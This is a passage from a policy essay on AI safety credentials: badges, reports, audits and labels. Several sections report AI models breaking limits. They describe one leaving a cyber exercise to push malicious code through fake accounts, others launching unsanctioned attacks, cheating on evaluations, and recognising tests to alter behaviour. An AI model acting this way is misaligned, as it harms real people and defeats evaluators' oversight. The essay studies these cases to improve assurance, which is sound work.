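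The city was not in a good position to do that. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Three quarters of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about automated hiring tools did not reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

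The 17 are only possible violations, because the auditors faced some of the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. Still, the difference between one and 17 suggests that the department missed problems it could have found. Complaints were unlikely to reveal these problems, because a rejected candidate rarely knows whether software scored the application and can't see how it scored anyone else. In Cihon and colleagues' terms, bias in a hiring tool is a credence attribute, which shows up only in many observations.

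The law failed at the point where employers decided whether to report, so its failure is not good evidence against detailed reports. The reports gave a separate figure for each group, which is close to a safety profile, and an applicant who found one could learn something useful from it. If the city had required a pass-or-fail badge on the same terms, it would have had the same problem, and the few badges it got would have contained less information.

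### Whether developers do more safety work

The accord, the certificates and the New York audits provide evidence about what assessors cover, how many companies take part and how schemes go wrong, but almost no evidence about whether developers with a credential do more to make their systems safe. Simply comparing certified and uncertified developers would not answer that, because careful companies may be more likely to apply, as with ISO 14001, or dubious ones may be, as with TRUSTe.

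Repeated tests of the same systems would help more. AIUC retests agents every quarter, so it should be able to see whether certified agents resist attacks better than they did when they applied. Better results on the tested attacks could come from real safety work or from narrow preparation. To tell which, testers would also have to measure something that doesn't count toward certification. At Brightdesk, the success rate of refund attacks fell from 3% to 0.5%, but nobody repeated the attempts to make the agent misstate shop policy. If the agent's failure rate on those had risen from 15% to 20%, pursuing the badge would have drawn effort away from honesty. If it had fallen, the work on refunds might have made the agent more careful in general.

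Such a study would need larger tests than Brightdesk's. A rise from 15% to 20% could easily be due to chance with 300 attempts before and 300 after, but that would be unlikely with 1,000 each time. The testers would also have to keep the extra measurements secret from the developer until the study ended, or the developer might start trying to improve them.

It would also help if some developers got their credentials later than others for reasons unrelated to safety. The six companies that signed the accord agreed to the same deadlines in December, so none of them can serve as a comparison for the rest, and Microsoft and Amazon differ from the six in too many other ways to serve as one. A state running a pilot has more freedom to stagger the credentials. If more developers applied than Connecticut's verifiers could assess in the first year, the state could choose the order by lottery, test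 all the applicants at the start, and test them all again before the verifiers assessed the second group.

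## What tests of AI models show about checkable proxies

Nobody has yet run a trial that gives AI developers credentials at different times. But developers have competed over public test scores for years, and researchers have studied how they do it. Researchers have also examined two assumptions behind any credential based on test results, that safety tests measure safety and that AI models behave the same way in tests as in use.

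### Twenty-seven tries at one score

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models that began in 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a method similar to chess ratings. The scores measure what visitors like, not safety. But journalists, researchers and AI companies follow them closely, so the Arena can show how developers respond when a lot depends on a single public score.

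Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million votes covering 243 models. They found that the Arena had an unannounced policy of letting a few companies test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the score they liked best. Meta had 27 private versions on the main ranking in early 2025, before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

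Bond issuers shop for ratings in the same way. Picking the best of several results can raise a model's score even when the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of one model under different names. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance can easily explain the gap. If those margins cover 95% of the chance variation, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Scores vary more when the versions differ. Two variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

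Private testing also gives developers more practice material. When Singh and colleagues had three model versions on the site instead of one, the share of visitors' questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. A certifier that reuses its attacks and lets large customers take extra practice tests would give those customers a similar advantage over a start-up.

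Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they began investigating after noticing that the site showed visitors their model less often than rival models. They could not see the scores of Meta's private versions, so the study shows that Meta could choose among many results, but not how many points it gained by doing so.

Developers can have innocent reasons to test several versions. They often finish with a few candidates that are each better at different tasks, and they have to pick one. But if they pick by Arena score, they give up whatever the other candidates did better, which might include safety. This can happen even when engineers spend just as much time on safety, so it is a separate problem from the diverted effort in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company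 to a small number of private versions, such as three at a time.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A developer can also get a better safety score by building a more capable model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, which combined its results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on various safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means safer behaviour.

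| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as awarding a scholarship | 0.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not falling back on stereotypes when the facts are unclear | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
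| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so ETHICS correlates more strongly with general capability than one capability test typically does with another.

Suppose a certifier gave a badge to the half of these models that scored highest on ETHICS. If the scores follow a bell curve, about four in five badges would go to models in the more capable half. If the badge were for low sycophancy instead, only about a quarter would. A developer could earn the ETHICS badge by renting a bigger model, without doing any safety work. Ren and colleagues call presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety "safetywashing".

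A shop may not care why an agent avoids misconceptions, but it makes a mistake if it treats the badge as evidence about other risks. Ren and colleagues point out that a more capable system may have fewer accidents but do more damage when misused. A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good, either, since a test that measured nothing would also have one.

The models in the study are now more than two years old, and newer evidence gives less reason to expect safety to improve with capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran simulated cybersecurity exercises on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made attacks outside its instructions more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. For example, Astra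 invented identities to deceive software developers. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, so the result shows what the model attempts rather than what customers would see.

Models can also raise their scores in ways their testers did not intend. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of models' cyber capabilities. A certifier that records only whether the model completed a task would count some of that cheating as skill.

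### When a model can tell that it is in a test

A test of any product covers a small sample of situations, and customers will bring others. AI models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. A refrigerator could do this only if its manufacturer designed it to.

In December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Models may also respond to who seems to be asking. Krywko describes experiments in which the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to users who seemed to work at AI laboratories.

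An agent can make a pass mark unreliable even if it recognises only some of the test attacks. Suppose an agent makes unauthorised refunds in 2% of refund attacks, twice the limit that Brightdesk's certifier allows. If it recognises four in five of the test attacks and resists all of those, testers will measure a rate of about 0.4%. Its chance of passing a 400-attempt test rises from about 10% to 98%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the certifier more confident in the 0.4% figure without correcting it.

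How often this happens is uncertain. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that the models tested could not reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use. Well-made tests can therefore still be informative, at least for some models. But in April 2026 AISI also named models' awareness of being tested as an important limitation of its work, and a certifier would have to check again whether each new model can tell a test from real use.

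An incident in July 2026 shows how hard such behaviour is to interpret. AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

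*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also attacked in many situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Believing that it is in a test can therefore make a model behave worse as well as better, and its correct answers to questions about harm give a certifier poor evidence of what it will do.

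*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less in these replays but said more often that they were in a test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A pass mark would not distinguish between the two explanations. Looking only at runs in which the model never mentions a test may not separate them either, because a model that doesn't mention a test may still suspect one. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models no longer show in their reasoning that they have recognised the user.

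Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. That seems right, because Mythos 5 reasoned that some people were simulated when they were real. However, a credential usually shows only the passes.

Watching models in real use would avoid some of these problems. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Steinhardt objected that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen.

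### Claims that behaviour can't settle

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws and standards increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks some hidden property, such as a secret objective. A model that conceals the property during tests produces the same results as a model that never had it. Behavioural tests are therefore much weaker evidence for this kind of claim than for some others.

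| Claim about a model | Are tests of behaviour enough? | Is evidence from inside the model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Its bias or robustness stays within stated bounds | Yes | No |
| It has a particular capability | Yes | No |
| It has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| It does not deceive | No | Yes |

The second row applies only to showing that a model has a capability. A model that fails a task may succeed with more computing power, and AISI has found that raising the usual limits changes the measured result. A model's failure at a task therefore supports a weaker claim than its success would, though a badge could rest on either.

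Seth and Sankarapu also rate how well four kinds of evidence cover five types of failure in AI agents: blackmail by an agent with inside access, escalation towards loss of control, drifting goals, deceptive alignment (a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims) and hidden objectives. One kind of evidence is the model's behaviour. The other three come from inside the model: tracing the circuits that produce an answer, reading internal activity with a simple classifier called a probe, and disabling parts of the model to see what changes. Behavioural evidence does worst on hidden objectives and deceptive alignment.

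These ratings, on a four-point scale from weak to very strong, are the researchers' judgements, not measured detection rates, and another pair of experts might fill in the table differently. The logic behind the low ratings for behaviour is more convincing than the ratings themselves. Suppose a bank thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has a hidden objective, and that such an agent would pass 95% of behavioural audits. If honest agents always pass, a pass lowers the bank's estimate only to about 9.5%, while a failure raises it to 100%.

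But the word "cannot" in the title is too strong for some models. A model can conceal a property only if it can tell when it needs to, and the models that Souly and colleagues tested could not do that reliably. If a model with a hidden objective would reveal it in half of all audits, a pass would cut the bank's estimate to about 5%, so behavioural tests would provide some evidence, though limited.

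Evidence from inside a model has its own weaknesses. Seth and Sankarapu cite work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then out of a million responses, a probe that catches 95% would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 9,990, so about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. Developers could also train models to satisfy the probe, which would turn it into another proxy. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this risk and propose requiring three kinds of internal evidence to agree, with an outside body setting the minimum thresholds. Such methods need access to a model's internals, which independent assessors rarely have.

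Seth and Sankarapu also try to explain why weak evidence persists, describing an "incentive gradient" that favours easier checks. Companies want to release products quickly, governments want their national industries to compete, and tests of behaviour are easier to run than studies of a model's internals. Once a regulator accepts an easily checked proxy, they argue, later rules tend to include it too.

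California's legislation offers some support for the theory. SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, would have required outsiders to assess the safety of the most advanced models. Under its successor, SB 53, developers still report on catastrophic risks, but the law relies on disclosure and incident reports. But lawmakers may simply have dropped an unpopular requirement to get a bill passed. Seth and Sankarapu describe the feedback loop as an expectation, not a proven cause. They checked only four of the 21 laws, standards and other instruments in their survey against the original texts, and have no measurements over time to show that the problem is growing.

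### Checks worth passing for their own sake

Some checkable work still prevents harm, whether or not it provides evidence about a model's hidden properties. For example, Brightdesk's payment software blocks the agent from refunding more than $100 without a person's approval. An assessor can test that limit in minutes, and it holds even if an attacker fools the agent completely. Lowering it to $50 would halve the maximum loss from a single successful attack, even though the agent would be just as easy to trick.

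Recent break-ins show the value of such controls. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines the four break-ins by Claude models that preceded the White House accord. In each, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and left it connected. Anyone who checked the connection could have found the fault without understanding the model.

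Monitoring and incident reporting are also useful in themselves. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team discovered the Mythos 5 incident on 28 July when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its systems. AISI published its account a week later so other laboratories could check their own tests for the same weakness. Patching known software flaws is also useful in itself, because neither people nor AI agents can exploit a patched flaw. AISI argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

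Still, the certifier has to check that these controls work, not just that they exist. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. It found the fourth only after discovering that the search had missed some transcripts in which a model had internet access. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The first search alone would have met a criterion that required only that the company search its records.

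A credential built on controls like these could reward work that makes systems safer but still draw effort away from other safety problems. A small experiment by Singh and colleagues comes closest to testing whether this happens. They trained three versions of one model for the same number of steps, with material from Chatbot Arena making up none, 30% or 70% of the training data. The Arena material displaced data on mathematics, code, languages and following instructions.

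| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate against a rival model on Arena-style questions | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena-style score more than doubled, while general knowledge fell slightly. This is good evidence that a developer can greatly raise a public score without improving the model more broadly. But the loss in general knowledge was small, nobody measured safety, and Arena rankings are not safety certificates. Developers do chase scores, and some of the scores they might chase are poor proxies for safety, but no study has yet shown a safety certificate drawing a developer's work away from safety.

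## Experiments on how people read labels and reports

Blackwell's theorem that a full report is at least as useful as a badge assumes that reading takes no effort. Researchers have tested how people use labels and reports when reading takes effort. Few of these experiments involve AI, and the best evidence comes from studies of food labels.

### Nutrition tables and summary marks

The nutrition table on a food packet resembles Brightdesk's table of test results, because it gives several accurate figures and leaves the judgement to the reader. Rothman, Housam and colleagues (2006), in *Patient Understanding of Food Labels*, asked 200 primary care patients questions about such tables, and the patients answered 69% correctly. Only 32% could work out how much carbohydrate was in a bottle of soda that held two and a half servings. The label gave the amount for one serving, so patients had to notice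 the number of servings and multiply. A shop that reads "2 successes in 400 refund attacks" faces a harder problem, because it also needs to know how many attacks to expect.

A five-level grade improved shoppers' choices more than either a more detailed label or a binary one in *Impact of Different Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labels on Consumer Purchasing Intentions*. Ducrot, Julia and colleagues (2016) had 11,981 French adults fill a basket in a simulated online supermarket, with a randomly chosen type of label or none. They scored each basket on a scale from −15 to 40, where lower is healthier. Compared with no label, a single five-colour grade, which France later adopted as the Nutri-Score, improved the average score by 0.62 points. Separate traffic lights for each nutrient improved it by 0.37 points, and a green tick on the healthier products improved it by 0.35.

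In a laboratory experiment with 691 French shoppers, Crosetto, Lacroix and colleagues (2020) also found that the Nutri-Score improved the nutritional quality of shopping baskets more than the other labels tested, including one that printed the amount of each nutrient.

*Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of label on 1,266 products in 60 supermarkets and analysed about 1.7 million purchases. The effects were on average 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. The Nutri-Score again did best, raising purchases of the healthiest third of products by 14%. It did not reduce purchases of the rest, so the nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought improved by only 2.5%.

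These trials support adding a summary to a detailed table more than replacing the table, because real packets still carried it. They also suggest caution about experiments that ask people what they would buy, as most research on security and AI labels does.

### Security labels for smart devices

Pardis Emami-Naeini and her colleagues have studied labels for internet-connected products such as cameras and thermostats. They began by interviewing 24 people who had bought such a product. According to the summary in *SAFER* (2020), most had not considered privacy or security when choosing it, and those who looked for the information found it difficult or impossible to get.

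In *Ask the Experts* (2020), Emami-Naeini, Agarwal and colleagues asked 22 privacy and security experts, over three rounds of questions, what a label should tell buyers, and then interviewed 15 consumers about the results. The experts listed 47 factors, according to *Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (2023). That was far too many to fit on a box, so Emami-Naeini and colleagues proposed spreading them over two layers, a short label on the box and a longer one online.

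They then tested single items from the label on 1,371 people online. Values meant to signal more risk, such as the sale of data to third parties, generally made people see more risk. But people's willingness to buy didn't always change with the risk they saw, sometimes because they thought the safer option would be less convenient. In a later experiment with 180 people, participants were willing to pay a substantial premium for devices with better security and privacy.

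How much buyers care about security also depends on the product. In *Security Update Labels* (2019), more than 1,400 people chose between devices that differed in price, features and how long the maker promised security updates. The promise accounted for 8% to 35% of the choice, with the higher figures for products that people thought risky. Emami-Naeini and colleagues likewise found that buyers cared about security in a home camera but not in a smart toothbrush. A shop may similarly want more detail about an agent that can issue refunds than about one that drafts product descriptions.

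### A badge with a link

An executive order in May 2021 required the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify criteria for a security label on smart devices. NIST's *Consumer Cybersecurity Labeling for IoT Products* (2021) compared three kinds of label.

| Kind of label | Example | NIST's assessment for smart devices |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive, giving facts without a judgement | Nutrition table | Leaves consumers to decide what is acceptable |
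| Graded | EU energy label | Does not fit criteria that set one minimum standard |
| Binary | ENERGY STAR | Takes the least mental effort and suits buyers without time or expertise |

The order had asked for criteria that reflected increasingly thorough testing, so the objection to grades is weaker than it looks. NIST chose a single minimum instead, partly because people disagreed about what a higher grade should mean. Some schemes give higher grades to riskier kinds of product, such as baby monitors, and others to products that passed harder tests, so a shopper could easily mistake one meaning for the other.

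NIST's *Recommended Criteria for Cybersecurity Labeling for Consumer Internet of Things (IoT) Products* (2022) recommends a binary mark with a web address or scannable code that leads to more detail. This lets experts see what the manufacturer declared without burdening everyone else. The detail can also change after the product ships. In its 2021 draft, NIST said that nobody knew how many shoppers would scan the code, and called for tests.

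The draft also warned that shoppers might treat labelled products as good and unlabelled ones as bad. They might also take the label as a sign of complete security, though only a small minority did so in the studies the draft cited. NIST's remedy was public education, including an online statement that labelled products are not necessarily more secure than unlabelled ones. But shoppers who don't follow the link won't see that statement, and they probably need it most.

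The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted the idea in March 2024 as the US Cyber Trust Mark. The FCC (2026) says it conditionally approved 11 private organisations to administer the labels and chose UL Solutions, which grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, to lead them. In June 2025 the agency paused the programme over UL's joint venture and testing sites in China, and UL stepped down that December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program* (2026) reports that Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, disputed the need for the FCC's investigation, arguing that the agency could simply require UL to test outside China.

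In April 2026, the FCC appointed a non-profit, the ioXt Alliance, as the new leader of its Cyber Trust Mark labelling programme. The FCC is still deciding basic questions, including the label's design, how the online registry will display product information, and what happens if an administrator withdraws (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*). Under the proposal, manufacturers would have to renew their certification every three years, and the FCC may check baby monitors and home cameras more often (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, 2026). Public comments are due by 23 December. One commissioner hopes that labelled products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*).

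The delay came from a dispute over who should run the programme, so it is not evidence against the format. But it means nobody has been able to observe whether real shoppers understand the mark or scan the code, nearly five years after NIST's recommendation.

### What people read into an AI seal

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) tested a real Swiss seal, the Digital Trust Label, which covers 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The researchers interviewed 12 people, then surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Each survey participant chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as music recommendations, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis or hiring. They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust each system and how willing they would be to use it. They then learned about the seal and rated the same systems again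 with the seal.

Trust and willingness to use the AI rose in both cases, and more for the high-stakes uses. The survey had no group that gave a second rating without seeing a seal, so some of the rise may have come from people guessing what the researchers wanted.

The label doesn't show how often an AI system is right. One interviewee wanted it to distinguish a system that is correct 99% of the time from one that is correct 80% of the time, and some worried that the label could create "blind trust". Others may not have noticed that accuracy was missing. A company that encrypts data properly may also be more careful about accuracy, so some extra trust could be reasonable. But a patient who relies on a diagnosis because of the seal is trusting the system's accuracy, which the auditors did not measure. The criteria that are on the label also caused confusion. Eleven of the 12 interviewees understood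 "security" roughly as the label defined it, but only two understood "fair user interaction" that way.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether seals raise trust. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026) reports three studies in which a simple label increased trust in AI and people's intention to use it. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found generally no effect, except that trust rose among people who trusted the institution issuing the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but understood those seals least. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), 520 people imagined handing inherited money to an automated adviser. Certification or verification of the adviser had almost no effect on their trust, but learning whether the investment had succeeded had a large effect.

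These differences could reflect how familiar the seal was, who issued it or how the researchers described it. None of the three shows how people behave after months with a certified product. *Certified But Imperfect*, an experiment with 644 participants summarised by the vendor OwnYourAI, comes closer to that question. Certification raised trust and lowered vigilance at first, but the effect faded with use. When a certified system turned out to be unreliable, users were more disappointed and lost more trust than they did with an unreliable uncertified one. Experience can therefore correct users' trust in a misleading seal, but only for failures they can see, such as wrongful refunds.

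A seal can also change what people think of products without one. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, people trusted unlabelled systems less after seeing labelled ones. Unravelling depends on buyers inferring that products without a seal are worse, but this inference misleads them when few good developers have applied for one. For example, if 80 of 100 agents are safe and 10 of the safe ones are certified, 78% of the uncertified agents are still safe.

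The clearest case of people inferring too much from a label involves AI-generated images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) showed social media posts to more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe. The labels stated only that AI had made an image, and they were always correct. Yet participants used them to judge whether the post's claim was true. They became less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. A missing AI label doesn't indicate whether a claim is true. For example, a real photograph of an old flood can accompany a false report of a new one.

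Even a label that people understand may not change what they do. In a 2026 experiment, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to take their side. Some saw no label and others saw one of three increasingly serious warnings. A plain notice that they were talking to an AI had no detectable effect. A warning that the chatbot was sycophantic reduced moral trust in it by 0.18 standard deviations. This means that if one person who saw that warning and one who saw no label were picked at random, the first would trust the chatbot less about 55% of the time. The warnings had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people. Surveys that measure only trust may therefore overstate how much a label protects people.

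### What investors did with longer audit reports

The people who choose AI systems for large companies read documents as part of their job, so experiments with shoppers may underestimate how well they use detailed reports. Financial auditing offers a test of how such readers respond to more detail. For decades, an auditor's report on a company's accounts was close to a pass-or-fail credential, and almost every listed company received the same clean opinion in nearly the same words. Since 2013, auditors of companies with a premium listing in London have also had to describe the main risks of error they found and how they dealt with them. International standards later called these "key audit matters", and the United States began requiring "critical audit matters" in 2019.

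*Consequences of adopting an expanded auditor's report in the United Kingdom* (Gutierrez, Minutti-Meza and colleagues, 2018) looked at share prices and trading volumes when companies released their reports. If the added detail had given investors important new information, prices or volumes should have moved more than before. The study found no significant change in investors' reactions, audit fees or audit quality. *The Disclosure and Consequences of U.S. Critical Audit Matters* (Burke, Hoitash and colleagues, 2023) also found little market reaction in the United States.

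Lennox, Schmidt and Thompson (2023) found in *Why are expanded audit reports not informative to investors?* that companies had already disclosed most of the risks in earlier annual reports, earnings announcements or calls with analysts. Investors could have read the new sections of the audit reports carefully and still had no reason to trade.

This makes the finding a poor guide to AI. A shop considering Brightdesk's agent has no earlier annual report showing how often the agent misstates shop policy, and Brightdesk didn't know either before the first test. A detailed AI report would contain more new information than a longer financial report, at least until buyers had other sources.

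Lenders, who negotiate each contract and can ask questions, may also have used the reports differently from shareholders. *Expanded Auditor's Report Disclosures and Loan Contracting* (Porumb, Zengin-Karaibrahimoglu and colleagues, 2021) found that after the British change, affected companies got cheaper and longer loans than similar companies. A corporate buyer's position when buying AI is closer to a lender's than a shareholder's.

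The extra detail also affected the companies being audited. Burke and colleagues found that American managers rewrote the notes to their accounts that critical audit matters referred to, presumably because they expected readers to look there. Reid, Carcello and colleagues (2019) found that after the British reform, fewer companies reported profits that only just met analysts' forecasts, a common sign of manipulated accounts. This conflicts with Gutierrez and colleagues, who found no change in audit quality, though the two teams used different measures and comparison groups. If Reid and colleagues are right, the extra detail made these narrowly met forecasts less common even though the market barely reacted to it. Brightdesk might likewise work on reducing its agent's false statements if it knew that a report would name it and publish the 15% figure.

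Highlighting some details in a report can draw readers' attention away from the rest. Sirois, Bédard and Bera (2018) tracked people's eye movements as they read a company's accounts. Readers turned to the related notes sooner when the auditor's report listed key audit matters, but they spent less time on the rest of the accounts when it listed several. A list of tested risks could similarly lead someone assessing an AI system to overlook the risks that nobody tested.

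### Who reads what buyers skip

The American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that laws requiring businesses to inform their customers seldom work. For such a law to help, legislators must pick the right information, businesses must present it properly, and customers must read it, understand it and use it well. Failure at any step defeats the purpose. Lawmakers still like disclosure because it looks like action, costs the government little and offends few people.

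Simpler documents solve only part of the problem. Ben-Shahar and Schneider distinguish overload, when one disclosure contains too much, from accumulation, when people face too many disclosures. A small shop that used 30 software products, each with a forty-page report, would have 1,200 pages to read. Cutting every report to four pages would still leave 120, on top of everything the shop receives about insurance, leases and payment cards.

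Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read very little of it. At these rates, a seller with terrible terms would lose at most about 0.2% of its customers. This weakens the argument for disclosure that a minority of careful readers would force sellers to offer good terms to everyone.

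Someone else can read a report on the buyers' behalf. Suppose Brightdesk's report takes $1,000 of staff time to read and would save an average shop $200 in losses. The average shop would lose $800 by reading it. An insurer that covers 500 such shops would save $100,000 for the same $1,000, and could pass on what it learned by charging more to insure the riskier agents. Analysts and journalists can also spread the cost over many readers, although they may struggle to get those readers to pay.

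AI assurance already has some intermediaries of this kind, including Zeltser, who reviewed AIUC-1 for buyers, and the students who looked for New York's bias audits. But an insurer cares about the losses it covers, which might include refunds but not false statements about a returns policy, and journalists favour famous companies. Intermediaries also can't obtain some documents, such as most SOC 2 reports.

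In interviews about AI labels, *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also found a tension between simplicity and completeness, and that different readers have different needs. No single document can suit a shop owner with a minute to spare, a retailer's security team and an insurer's engineers. One set of tests can serve all three if the certifier publishes its results in layers, with a short mark that leads to a table and then to the evidence. Since most people will stop at the mark, the certifier can't rely on the lower layers to correct a false impression the mark gives. If Brightdesk's badge said "passed refund and privacy tests" instead of "certified", a shop owner who read nothing else would have less reason to assume the agent tells customers the truth.

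## Formats that keep more of the information

A badge that names the tests a product passed would still leave out by how much it passed, how hard the testers tried and what has changed since. Researchers, certifiers and insurers have developed formats that include some of this information. The table compares six of them by which of the five kinds of missing information they include: distance from the threshold, mix of strengths and weaknesses, scope, strength of evidence, and age.

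| Format | Losses it repairs | Main cost | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of assurance | Strength of evidence | Auditors' time and deeper access | Buy the deepest audit for its safest product |
| Scorecard by domain | Mix of strengths and, roughly, distance from a threshold | Expert reviewers | Publish documents that earn points |
| Standard reporting | Scope and strength of evidence | Staff time | Answer every item vaguely |
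| Safety case | Scope, strength of evidence and, if someone maintains it, age | Expert writers and readers | Argue for a narrow claim |
| Expiry and retesting | Age | Repeated tests | Describe a major change as minor |
| Guarantee or insurance | None directly, but it can make false claims of quality expensive | Capital and premiums | Buy cover from an insurer that doesn't inspect |

### Levels of confidence in an audit

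The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose grade how much a reader can trust an audit's conclusion, not safety. An auditor could conclude at level 3 that a company's safeguards are poor, or at level 1 that they look good.

Level 1, limited assurance, is the short outside test of one system described earlier. Auditors can switch the system's safety filters on and off, and they may find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but they would miss anything the company deliberately hid. Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost at roughly $300,000 to $600,000.

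At level 2, moderate assurance, auditors also interview staff in several departments, read records of past incidents and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can find negligence, but probably not a long-running effort to conceal something. This might cost $1 million or more.

A level 3 audit, which gives high assurance, lasts for years. Auditors can examine any system or decision, including the inner workings of every model, and should detect most concealment. Someone other than the company must pay them. At level 4, very high assurance, auditors assume that the company is trying to deceive them. Several independent teams use tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections, as they might to verify a treaty between the United States and China. Either level could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought neither was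 feasible yet, and guessed that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

Suppose one developer in five has a serious hidden problem, and that a level 1 audit would find 30% of such problems and a level 2 audit 70%. The chance of a hidden problem is still about 15% after a clean level 1 audit, and about 7% after a clean level 2 audit. A badge has to show the level next to the finding, because "audited" alone would hide this difference, and "level 2" alone could be worse, since a buyer might mistake the number for a safety grade.

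*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the scope of these audits as the broadest known in the literature. It also describes a more modest option, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 checklist, which evaluators can use to show that they had baseline independence, access and transparency. AEF-1 does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system.

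### Scorecards

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* comes close to a safety profile. It grades nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded the domains they knew about. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades into an overall grade. The table shows four of the companies.

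| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
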